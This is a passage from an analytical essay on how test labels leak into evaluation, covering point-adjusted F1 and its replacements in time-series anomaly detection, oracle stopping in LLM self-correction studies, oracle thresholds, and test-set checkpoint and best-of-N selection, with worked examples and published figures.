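There are sensible reasons to use point adjustment. Xu and colleagues argue that operators don't care about individual moments, and that an alarm anywhere in an anomalous segment is acceptable "if the delay is not too long". *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the method as realistic for power plants and similar sites, where it matters whether the detector caught the fault, not how often its score crossed the threshold. Labels are also often coarse. Kim and colleagues found moments inside SWaT's labelled segments that looked more like normal operation than like an attack, and it seems unfair to penalise a detector for not flagging them.

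These are good arguments against plain F1. A detector that raised one alarm at the start of each of the 50 incidents above, and no false alarms, would be close to ideal for an operator. But it would flag only 1% of the anomalous moments, so its plain F1 would be about 0.02, lower than the random detector's 0.03.

But they don't justify point adjustment, which counts successes and failures in different units. An alarm during a 100-minute incident counts as 100 true positives and a false alarm as one false positive, though the operator has to investigate both. In the example, the random detector would send 1,900 false alarms and 100 true ones, so 95% of its alarms would be false, not the 30% suggested by the adjusted precision of 0.70. The score also leaves out the condition about delay. Xu and colleagues reported the average delay separately, but the adjustment gives full credit for an alarm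 in the last minute of an incident.

To measure whether a detector caught each incident, an evaluator can count incidents without changing the detector's output. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The segment-wise F-score counts each labelled segment once, as caught or missed, and counts each unbroken run of flags that touches no labelled segment as one false alarm. The composite F-score combines the share of incidents caught with ordinary precision over individual time points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) recommends the composite score instead of point adjustment when one warning during an anomaly is enough.

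Applied to the same 50 incidents, the four measures give:

| Detector | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Segment-wise F1 | Composite F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt alarm per incident, no false alarms | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flags 2% of moments at random | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Flags every moment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Only the composite score gives a sensible result in all three rows. The segment-wise score works for random flags but fails when the detector flags everything, because the output is then a single run that touches every incident and so contains no false alarm. A score that counts incidents must therefore also penalize the time a detector spends raising false alarms.

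Point adjustment followed by F1 can be described as a single function of the output and the labels, rather than as rewriting the predictions. Any scorer is such a function, so one cannot reject the method just because it reads the labels. The problems are that readers mistake the result for an ordinary F1 and that guessing can earn such a high score. Some of the difference between adjusted and plain F1 is deserved, including the 0.98 gained by the detector with one prompt alarm per incident. Running a random detector through the same procedure shows how much of a score requires no skill.

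### What a formal analysis can settle

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines nine properties that a good metric should have and proves which of them each of 37 existing metrics has. For example, a metric should score a detector that catches an incident higher than an otherwise identical one that misses it. It should also reward fewer false alarms, fewer repeated alarms during one incident, and earlier alarms. None of the 37 has all nine properties. Point-adjusted F1 has three. It rewards catching an incident, and its score doesn't depend on where in a normal stretch the false alarms fall but does drop when a detector adds a single false flag to a normal stretch that had none. It has neither of the two properties that concern timing.

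The composite score has the same three properties as point-adjusted F1, but in the example above it gives a random detector 0.09, while point-adjusted F1 gives it 0.77. The property about where false alarms fall requires two outputs to get equal scores. The other eight properties require only that the better of two outputs score higher, by any amount, so a metric can satisfy one of them and still barely lower the score for a false alarm. These proofs can therefore show what a metric ignores, but they can't replace a test with random detectors.

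Wagner and colleagues also constructed two metrics. The first, LARM, has all nine properties but is very severe. Each false alarm subtracts two points, while catching every incident adds less than one in total, so a detector with a single false alarm scores below one that never raises any alarm. The second, ALARM, satisfies a more detailed list of properties and includes a setting for how many false alarms one detected incident can offset, which is two by default. With that default, the random detector in the example, which catches 43 incidents and raises more than 1,800 separate false alarms, would score hundreds of points below zero, while a silent detector would score zero. The right setting depends on the site, but the evaluator has to choose it openly, whereas under point adjustment it is determined by the length of the incidents. Both metrics assume that the labels are correct, which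 Kim and colleagues doubted for SWaT.

### Do the replacement metrics resist guessing?

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether detectors without skill can still score high under the metrics that have replaced point adjustment. It covers twelve metrics, including point-adjusted F1 as a control, and six benchmarks. The main benchmark is the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. For every series, Lyu produced 41 sets of anomaly scores that contain no information about where the anomaly is. They include pure noise, random walks (scores that drift up and down by chance), isolated or regular spikes, and one constant score.

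Lyu then ran six real detectors on each series and recorded the best result under each metric. A metric fails on a series if a no-skill attempt reaches at least 90% of that result. Lyu calls a metric "gameable" if it fails on a quarter of the series or more. For a selection of the metrics, the failure rates on the UCR archive were:

| Metric | One random attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
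|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a single attempt, none of the replacement metrics was gameable on any of the benchmarks, whereas point-adjusted F1 was gameable from about the first attempt. In that sense the field fixed the problem that Kim and colleagues described. The replacements differ when someone makes many attempts and reports the best one, which can only be identified using the labels.

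Affiliation F1 gives credit for flags that are close to an anomaly in time, and it is very lenient. A typical random attempt scores 0.68, and Lyu found that a detector could be off by four times the length of the anomaly and still score nearly as well as the best real detector. At 41 attempts, affiliation F1 failed on 98% of series, compared with about 76% for point-adjusted F1.

The gap between the ROC and precision-recall metrics has a different cause. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous moment has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For a detector without skill this is 0.5 on average, but it can vary a lot from one attempt to the next. A random walk drifts slowly, so it may happen to be high throughout a short anomaly, and then the area is close to 1. With enough attempts, this will probably happen at least once.

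The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall, and the precision of random flags roughly equals the share of anomalous moments. In the UCR archive, that share is typically 0.34%. A typical random attempt scored 0.006 by this metric. Even the best of 41 random attempts typically reached only 0.03, far below the best real detector's 0.51.

VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are versions of these two areas that tolerate imprecise segment boundaries. They come from the same researchers and software package, and papers often report them interchangeably. With 41 attempts, VUS-ROC failed on 131 series where VUS-PR did not, and the reverse never happened.

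The 98% and 60% figures need care because Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series. Trying 41 random seeds and reporting the one with the best average over the whole archive would inflate the score much less, since good luck on some series would offset bad luck on others. If the ROC area varied by about 0.25 from series to series, the average over 250 series would vary by less than 0.02, and the best of 41 averages would be around 0.53. The results are more worrying for people who report only a few series or tune each one separately.

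The precision-recall metrics also fail on some benchmarks. On NAB, a benchmark of 52 series where about 10% of time points are typically anomalous, the best of 41 attempts reached the 90% mark on 25% of series under VUS-PR and on 25% to 29% under PA%K. On SMD, by contrast, even affiliation F1 failed on only 7% of series, because the real detectors scored too high there to be matched by luck. Lyu recommends using precision-recall metrics or PA%K, stating the number of attempts next to the score, and repeating the test on one's own data.

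## Retrying until the answer matches the label

Oracle stopping means using the label to decide when a model should stop revising its answer. With language models, evaluators have done this more often than they have edited the answers themselves, the way point adjustment rewrites a detector's output.

It comes from research on self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its own answers. The usual loop has four steps:

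1. The model answers the question.
2. The harness asks the model to find problems with its answer.
3. The harness asks for a better answer in light of those problems.
4. The harness either stops or goes back to step 2.

With oracle stopping, the harness checks each answer against the label, starting with the first, and stops at a match, so the model never reviews a correct answer. A harness that always runs two rounds doesn't need the label to decide when to stop.

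*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model abandoning a correct answer when prompted to review it. The problem is to find how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the answer to $37.50. With oracle stopping, the harness would have kept the $75 without prompting for a review.

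### RCI and Reflexion

In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced a loop of this kind called RCI, in which a model "Recursively Criticizes and Improves" its output. They tested it with GPT-3.5 on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, and accuracy rose on all eight. The model could revise each answer at most twice, and the harness stopped the loop when the answer matched the label.

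An appendix gives the results without the label. Accuracy fell on seven of the eight sets and rose by 0.4 points on the other. On GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, the model's first answers scored 78.0%. Revision raised this to 85.4% with the label and lowered it to 72.8% without it. On CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the first answers scored 64.6%, and revision raised this to 68.1% with the label and lowered it to 46.1% without it. Kim and colleagues describe the label as a source of feedback and say that performance drops without it. But the main results table has the label-aware scores, and a reader who looks only there will conclude that the model can correct itself.

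In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. One test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the harness told the model whether its answer matched the label. The model retried each failed question until it had failed three times in a row. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to look up the articles itself, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant text. The paper describes the second improvement as correction "without access to the ground truth answer". The model never saw the answer, but the harness used it to decide which questions the model should retry.

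For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They argue that methods which use a benchmark's own tests to debug a program cannot report pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single submission. Their system instead wrote its own tests, up to six per problem. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark but fell from 80% to 77% on another benchmark, MBPP. Test quality explains much of the difference. Among programs that passed the system's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. If the system had used the benchmarks' tests, no wrong program would have passed, and the drop on MBPP would not have appeared.

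### What happened without the label

Huang and colleagues reran both kinds of question-answering experiment with and without the label. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and the same 100 from HotpotQA that Shinn and colleagues had used. They tested GPT-4 on the same HotpotQA questions and, to save money, on random samples of 200 from each of the other two sets. Each model could revise its answer at most twice.

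| Model and questions | First answer | Oracle stopping | No label, one round | No label, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

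Oracle stopping raised every score. Two rounds without the label lowered every score.

The largest difference is for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the two procedures end up 47.9 points apart. There, the label mainly helped by keeping right answers from being changed. By the identity for revising every answer, if the model fixed as many errors in both runs, it must have spoiled about 63% of its right answers in the run without the label. Even if it fixed none in that run, it must have spoiled about 45% of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. They conclude that self-correction depends above all on preventing changes from right answers to wrong ones, which the harness had used the label to do.

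The changes on HotpotQA could easily be chance, since GPT-3.5 gained three questions with the label and lost one without it. Huang and colleagues also avoided an earlier version of GPT-3.5 because it almost always judged its first answer to be correct, and a model that never changes its answers cannot turn a correct one into a wrong one. The size of the drop on CommonSenseQA is therefore specific to one model and one prompt from 2023, but the measurement error does not depend on either.

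### A guesser that knows when to stop

Consider a program that ignores the question and picks one of five options at random. It scores 20%. Now let it guess up to three times without repeating itself, with a harness that stops it when it hits the label. That is one first answer and two revisions, as in the experiments above. Its chance of success is

- 1/5 on the first guess,
- 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5 on the second, since it must miss once and then pick the right option out of four,
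- 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/5 on the third.

The total is 60%, and with five guesses it would be 100%. Without the label, the program can revise its guess any number of times and will still score 20%, because its last guess is no more likely to be right than its first, so all 40 extra points come from the harness.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison that kept the models' real first answers but replaced each revision with a random choice among the options not yet tried, again stopping once the answer matched the label. After two rounds, random guessing reached 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4, compared with 89.7% and 85.5% when the models revised their own answers. Critique and rewriting therefore gained GPT-3.5 less than two points over guessing and left GPT-4 more than five points below it. GPT-4 probably did worse because it could repeat a wrong answer, while the guesser always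 had to choose a new option.

The baseline works less well for open questions. A random number will almost never be the answer to a GSM8K problem, so a gain there is harder to dismiss as lucky guessing. But it can still come from resampling, in which the model tries again and the harness keeps the attempt that matches the label.

### Noticing errors and fixing them

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes oracle selection in visual grounding, where a model draws a box around an object described in words and then adjusts the box. For each image, the paper's own pipeline had scored whichever box overlapped most with the correct one, a choice nobody using the system could make. Selecting boxes this way also hid how much harm revision could do. In one setting, accuracy fell by 63 points, from 79.6% to 17.0%, but the usually quoted figure was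 a 31-point drop.

To correct itself, a model must notice that its answer is wrong and find a better one. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They gave five models 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning and averaged the results over ten runs. In one condition, the model simply reconsidered its answer. In the other, the harness first told it whether the answer was right, without revealing the label.

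The extra information raised accuracy by between 1.1 points, for DeepSeek-R1, and 7.4 points, for GPT-4o, compared with reconsidering unaided. When the harness confirmed a right answer, the models kept it 97% to 99.9% of the time. They were much less good at fixing the answers that it marked wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers fixed after the harness flagged them |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
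| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Random choice among the other three options | 33.3% |

Only two of the five models clearly beat random choice. Mistral Large and Llama fixed about half as many errors as random choice would have. Much of their gain came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, according to Tao and colleagues. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings from three years earlier.

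Without labels, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. Their accuracy still hardly changed, partly because most answers were right to begin with and changing a wrong one often produced another wrong one.

On another task, guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, the models were much worse at noticing their errors, and reconsidering made all five less accurate. Telling a model where its mistakes are is therefore not always enough for it to fix them. Whether it has more trouble finding mistakes or correcting them depends on the model and the task.

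Revision without the label can help, however. When Tao and colleagues gave the maths questions to non-expert crowd workers under the same rules, the workers' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Being told to agree or disagree with the earlier answer may have encouraged the models to make needless changes. On the film reviews, a more neutral prompt reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Tao and colleagues also tested two later models, including GPT-5.2, and again found no reliable benefit from reconsidering. The exact rates may not hold for today's best models.

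### When an oracle is a fair tool

The best defence of oracle feedback is that it separates a model's ability to fix errors from its ability to notice them. If a model rarely notices its errors, a test without the label shows little about how well it could fix them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* uses an oracle for this reason. The model reasons in separate steps. Once the oracle has marked an answer wrong, the model looks for its first faulty step, goes back to just before it and continues from there. Across eight models and six sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points. The oracle also made it possible to find that a model that went back far enough to remove the first mistake was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as one that left the mistake in place.

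The same paper reports that when the models had to judge their own answers, they broke 10.9% of the answers that were right at first and fixed 6.2% of those that were wrong. At those rates, the loop helps only a system that starts below about 36% accuracy. Most of the harm came from runs in which the model never reached an answer it accepted. Going back to the first answer in those runs, which requires no label, made the overall effect positive. The paper leaves open whether the method corrects reasoning or just resamples in a more organised way.

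In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take a stricter view. They class the RCI reasoning tests and Reflexion's HotpotQA tests as "unrealistic" and argue that such set-ups cannot answer any of the research questions they identify, which all concern whether self-correction works on its own, with outside information, or compared with other methods. An oracle can still help show where the process fails, provided that the label-blind score appears next to the oracle score. The RCI paper reports the two together only in its appendix, not in its main table.

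### Feedback that users really have

Another defence is that some tasks supply feedback in real use, as a compiler does for programmers. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works well when such feedback is reliable. The half of the RCI paper in which a model operates a computer is an example. The harness used no labels in its retries and had the model rewrite each action until it was in a form the computer could execute, usually with a limit of three tries.

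Even almost perfect feedback is legitimate if a user could get it too. A harness may let a model retry until a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts its proof, even if the scorer will then run the same check. The check requires only the theorem and the proof, and a user has both. Letting a model retry a maths question until its number matches the label is not legitimate, because a user who had the label would already have the answer.

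When a harness retries code until it passes tests, whether it is using the label depends on which tests it runs. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts invoices by date and supplies three tests. The benchmark grades the function with 20 other tests, which the model never sees. The harness may run the programmer's three tests as often as the finished product would. But if it keeps asking the model for new programs until the 20 grading tests pass, it is using oracle stopping. Those tests are the label, since they determine which programs count as correct. If they checked for the opposite sorting order, the harness would submit a different program.

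Keeping the contents of the grading tests secret does not solve this, because a harness that receives only "pass" or "fail" can still retry until it passes, as the five-option guesser did. In real use, the programmer has only the three tests and will sometimes accept a program that passes them but fails on other invoices, so a fair score has to include those failures.

Sometimes the user does own the full set of tests. A company moving old software to a new programming language may have thousands of tests from the old version and want only a program that passes them all. In that case the system would retry until the tests pass in real use, so an evaluation can include the retries. The evaluator should be able to show that the intended users have such tests, and should allow no more attempts than those users would pay for.

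Even legitimate feedback can make a comparison unfair. Kamoi and colleagues describe a system that can search the web while revising its answer but not while writing the first one. The improvement may then be due to the search, and the model might have done just as well by searching at the start. The comparison then overstates what revision contributed, although the final score is not inflated.

### Counting the answers that a repair breaks

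Without an oracle, an evaluator has to report both how many wrong answers the repair fixed and how many right ones it broke. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) does this for a system that keeps the original answer unless there is good reason to replace it. The system uses fixed rules to check the original reasoning for signs of error, such as faulty arithmetic. If it finds any, a stronger model writes up to three new solutions. The system accepts one only if it passes further checks, including whether its equations support its final answer. Labels are used only for scoring.

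On the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the original model had already answered all but 58 correctly. Xia compared guarded repair with simpler uses of the stronger model. The last column below adds only the fixed answers to the original score, which is what an evaluator would get by using the label to protect the right ones:

| Procedure | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy | Accuracy if the label protected right answers |
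|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Solve every question again | 13 | 47 | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| Solve only the suspicious ones again | 13 | 7 | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Three new solutions plus checks, without seeing the original | 12 | 3 | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Guarded repair | 17 | 0 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Solving every question again lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, but it would appear to raise accuracy by one point if the labels were used to keep right answers from being changed. The three simpler methods would then look almost equally good, although one of them makes 47 right answers wrong and another makes three wrong.

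Guarded repair also misses some correct solutions because it works without the label. The stronger model produced at least one correct solution for 25 of the 58 wrong answers, but for eight of those 25, the checks rejected every correct solution. Picking solutions with the label would have fixed all 25 and given a reported accuracy of 97.5%. On 1,000 problems from another set, ASDiv, with a much weaker model writing the first answers, guarded repair fixed 92 answers and broke none, which raised accuracy from 78.4% to 87.6%. Picking with the label would have given 91.4%.

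The method may break some answers even where the "broken" count is zero. With no broken answers among 1,319, the true rate could be as high as about 0.23%, by the usual rule of three divided by the number of cases. Three more runs on GSM8K fixed 19, 13 and 12 answers and broke 0, 1 and 2. Three more samples from ASDiv had 2, 4 and 6 broken answers. Chen and colleagues showed that recovered formatting can be mistaken for a corrected answer, so the count of fixed answers also needs some care.

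Xia also tried the system with fewer new solutions per question. With one, it fixed 6 answers and broke none, and with two it fixed 9 and broke 2. The main configuration uses three, which had the best balance of fixed and broken answers on these same test questions. Although the labels were never used to change individual answers, they seem to have influenced the choice of main configuration, so the later runs are probably a better guide to how the method would perform on new questions.

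## Choosing thresholds, checkpoints and attempts with test labels

Xia's choice of three new solutions per question didn't change any single answer. It settled which complete set of answers became the main result, and that is a repair too. If an evaluator has several sets of outputs for the same test and uses the labels to pick the one that counts, the result depends on the labels even though nobody has edited an output. With N candidate sets o₁ to o_N, the evaluator reports

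reported score = the largest of score(o₁, y), …, score(o_N, y).

The candidates may come from different decision thresholds, different stages of training or repeated attempts at the same questions.

### The best threshold in hindsight

Best-F1 is the highest F1 that a detector achieves on the test set at any threshold:

best-F1 = max over θ of F1(flag every item with a score of at least θ).

The evaluator tries every score in the test set as the threshold, computes F1 from the labels each time and keeps the highest F1. Suppose four items have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If only the first is anomalous, the best threshold is 0.9 and the detector flags one item. If the first three are anomalous, the best threshold is 0.5 and it flags three. The scores are the same in both cases, but the labels change the detector's decisions on the second and third items, so this is label-aware repair.

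*Detecting the Undetectable* reports its results at this threshold and gives the usual defence. Many detectors output only scores, and a separate rule turns those scores into alarms, so a poor rule could make a good detector look bad. The paper therefore gives every detector its best threshold, to compare how well the scores themselves separate anomalies from normal data.

No user can set that threshold, because finding it requires the labels of the data that the detector is supposed to classify. In their taxonomy of anomaly-detection metrics, Yang and colleagues describe best-F1 as a model's upper limit under "perfect threshold tuning".

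The usual way to measure separation without picking a threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item, with ties counting half. If the first and third of the four items above are anomalous, three of the four pairs of an anomaly and a normal item are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing gets 50 on average. AUROC uses the labels only for scoring, and it doesn't show that the detector could reach a particular F1 in use.

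Best-F1 also doesn't reliably remove the effect of the threshold from a comparison. *Detecting the Undetectable* reports, as its main result, an average improvement of 12.39 points in the area under the PA%K curve across seven detectors and four datasets. One detector, the Anomaly Transformer, improved by 57 points, about two thirds of the total, while the other six improved by about 5 points on average. Before the improvement, the Anomaly Transformer had a plain F1 of 0.05 on the PSM dataset. That can't be its best plain F1, because flagging every moment would have scored more than 0.4. The threshold was probably the one that maximised its point-adjusted F1, which was 0.97. So some of the average improvement may come from where the threshold was set rather than from better anomaly scores.

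Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Tesseract-AD*, instead report the F1 at the best threshold on the test labels as an "analysis-only" bound, not as the detector's performance. Their detector, developed at NVIDIA, had an F1 of about 0.244 with that threshold, and about 0.16 or 0.12 with two standard label-free ways of setting it. They use the gap to argue that the main weakness is now the choice of threshold, not the scores the detector produces.

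That conclusion seems too strong, because best-F1 has a floor. One of the possible thresholds flags everything, so if a share g of the items is anomalous, best-F1 cannot be lower than 2g/(1 + g). This test set had 5,000 anomalous points and 45,000 normal ones, which puts the floor at 0.18. The oracle threshold therefore beat a detector without any skill by only about 0.06, and both label-free thresholds did worse than flagging everything. (The paper also gives an anomaly rate of 1.18%, but its precision, recall and best threshold fit together only if the rate is about 10%.)

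Giving every detector its best threshold can also change which one scores highest. Gautam and colleagues compared their original detector with a faster version on a dataset from wafer manufacturing. At the oracle threshold, the faster version scored 0.180 and the original 0.167. With label-free thresholds, the faster version scored 0.092 and the original 0.109. The order reversed in the same way on a dataset of people falling.

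An oracle threshold is more useful for finding out why a detector fails. *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)* (Smits, 2026) reports oracle F1 next to achieved F1 for this purpose. If the achieved score is far below the oracle score, the threshold was poorly chosen. If even the oracle score is low, the detector's scores don't separate the classes.

This works only if both figures come from the same scoring procedure. Smits computes oracle F1 on windows of data, but achieved F1 on individual moments after further processing. On a room occupancy dataset, the achieved F1 is 0.666, even though the oracle F1, which is supposed to be the upper limit, is 0.074. On another dataset, GutenTAG, the oracle F1 is zero, so Smits classes it as undetectable. But the achieved F1 is 0.108, which is what flagging every moment would score when 5.7% of moments are anomalous.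 A true maximum over thresholds would be at least that high.

### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Reporting the highest measured score inflates the result even if all the candidates are equally good. Suppose each of N candidates has a true score of μ, and each measured score differs from μ by random noise with a standard deviation of σ. A candidate picked at random scores μ on average. The highest measured score is above μ on average, and the gap grows with N because a larger set is more likely to include a candidate with a lucky score.

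If the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, let Φ(z) be the chance that one score is less than z standard deviations above μ. The chance that all N are is Φ(z)^N. For N = 20, this is about one half at z = 1.82, so half the time the highest score is at least 1.82 standard deviations too high. The average is slightly more than that:

expected highest score = μ + e_N σ, where e₂₀ ≈ 1.87.

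With a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain is about 3.7 points. This amount of noise is realistic, because the score of a system with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard deviation of about 2 points on a 500-question test (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02).

| Number of equally good candidates | e_N | Expected gain with a 2-point standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
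| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

The first few candidates add the most, but the gain keeps growing as more are added. It disappears on a fresh test, where the winner would again score μ on average. Lyu's no-skill detectors benefited from the same selection effect when only the best of 41 attempts counted.

The gain is smaller if the candidates' scores tend to be too high or too low together, as is probably the case for successive versions of one model. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 20 scores is about 1.7 points too high instead of 3.7.

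Candidates can also differ in true quality, and then part of the gain is real. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The top scorer among 20 will look about 5.3 points better than the average candidate, but on new questions it will be about 2.6 points better. To learn how much of a gain is real, an evaluator has to choose the candidate on one set of items and measure it on another.

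### Choosing a checkpoint in graph-level anomaly detection

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Test scores go up and down during training, so an evaluator who measures them regularly and keeps the best checkpoint is taking the highest of many noisy scores. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured how much this adds in graph-level anomaly detection. The task is to spot unusual networks, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Detectors usually learn from normal graphs alone, because labelled anomalies are scarce. Choosing the checkpoint with labelled anomalies uses information that the task is supposed to withhold.

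Lu and Yan compared 21 detectors on nine datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. Twelve of the detectors come from UB-GOLD, a benchmark whose results later papers reuse, and nine are more recent. The UB-GOLD paper reports tuning the detectors' settings on the test set and describes the results as upper bounds. But UB-GOLD's code also keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, which the paper doesn't mention. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan inspected, eight use test labels to choose checkpoints or settings, five don't, and one is unclear. Lu and Yan don't claim that the published numbers came from this code.

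To isolate the effect, they let each training run finish, recorded test results along the way, and then applied several selection rules to the same run. Choosing the checkpoint with test labels, instead of using the final one, raised average AUROC by 5.12 points for the 12 UB-GOLD detectors (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24) and by 6.69 points for the eight recent detectors that have checkpoints. In a separate experiment, where the anomalies came from a different dataset than the normal graphs, the UB-GOLD detectors gained 9.84 points.

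Lu and Yan then examined where the gain comes from, using the 12 UB-GOLD detectors and leaving out the largest dataset because of its cost.

| How the evaluator chooses the checkpoint | AUROC gain over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| *Full test sets, average of three training seeds* | |
| Highest score with the real test labels | 5.32 |
| Highest score with shuffled test labels | 3.80 |
| The point in training that was best with another seed | 2.55 |
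| *Test sets split in half, one seed* | |
| Highest score on the half that supplies the result | 6.50 |
| Highest score on the other half | 2.86 |

In the shuffled condition, Lu and Yan reassigned the test labels at random 200 times. No checkpoint could then be truly better than another, and every AUROC should have been about 50. Picking the highest still gained 3.80 points, which is 71% of the real gain. Noise may account for less than 71% of the real gain, however, because the shuffled analysis took the highest score from the whole run, while UB-GOLD's rule stops after 30 measurements without improvement. The 3.80 points are therefore an upper limit on what that rule would gain from shuffled labels.

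The split test sets give a more direct estimate. Choosing checkpoints on one half and measuring them on the other gained 2.86 points, so about half of the 6.50-point gain came from choosing and reporting on the same graphs, and the rest came from checkpoints that were actually better.

How much the reported score is inflated depends on the user. For someone who has spare labelled anomalies to choose a checkpoint with, it is about 3.6 points too high. MUSE, one of the recent detectors, works this way, using a small labelled set kept separate from the test set. Someone without labelled anomalies can't choose a checkpoint this way, and if they use the final one, the reported score is the full 6.5 points too high.

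Lu and Yan also tried rules that need no labelled anomalies. One picks the checkpoint that gives the lowest average anomaly score to normal graphs held out from training. Others pick the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, or the one halfway through training. The held-out rule did best of those that could be applied to all 12 UB-GOLD detectors, but it was still 4.13 points behind choosing with test labels. The final checkpoint was 5.12 points behind, hardly better than a random checkpoint, which would have been 5.22 points behind on average.

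The held-out rule can also choose checkpoints that are much worse than the final ones. On another dataset, MUTAG, the detector SEGO scored 14.5 at the checkpoints the rule chose and 76.8 at the final checkpoints. As Lu and Yan point out, a better label-free rule may well exist, and it would narrow the gap.

The most extreme case is a detector called GLADPro on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. Its own code selects the checkpoint by test score, and it picked the first one, when the model had barely started learning. The AUROC was about 55 at that checkpoint and about 34 by the end of training.

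Choosing checkpoints with test labels raised the scores of the 12 detectors from UB-GOLD by anywhere from 3.4 to 9.7 points over the final checkpoint. InfoGraph-IF gained the most, scoring 69.5 with test labels and 59.8 at its final checkpoint. The lower score is below the 62.1 of a simple reference method based on graph size and counts of small patterns, which has no checkpoints to choose from. The top two detectors, SIGNET and CVTGAD, stayed ahead under every checkpoint rule. The order changed further down, but not all of that is due to the labels, because the rankings from the two main label-free rules, the final checkpoint and the held-out rule, differed from each other about as much as they did from the label-based ranking.

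Reporting the best of three random seeds instead of their average raised the final-checkpoint score by 2.57 points. Since e₃ is about 0.85, noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would produce that gain even if no seed were better than another. Test-tuned settings added less, 1.53 points over the default settings when the held-out rule chose the checkpoint, and some of that may be the ordinary benefit of tuning.

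### One right attempt or a right submission

An evaluator chooses a threshold or checkpoint once for a whole dataset. If a system attempts each question several times, the evaluator can use the labels to choose an attempt separately for each question, which raises the score much more.

Take a test of 100 questions with five independent attempts at each. The system always answers 40 of the questions correctly, has a 40% chance per attempt on another 40, and never gets the last 20. Its expected score depends on how the evaluator turns five attempts into one result:

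| What counts as the result | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The first attempt | 56.0% |
| The most common answer, if all wrong attempts at a question agree | 52.7% |
| The most common answer, if no two wrong attempts agree | 68.6% |
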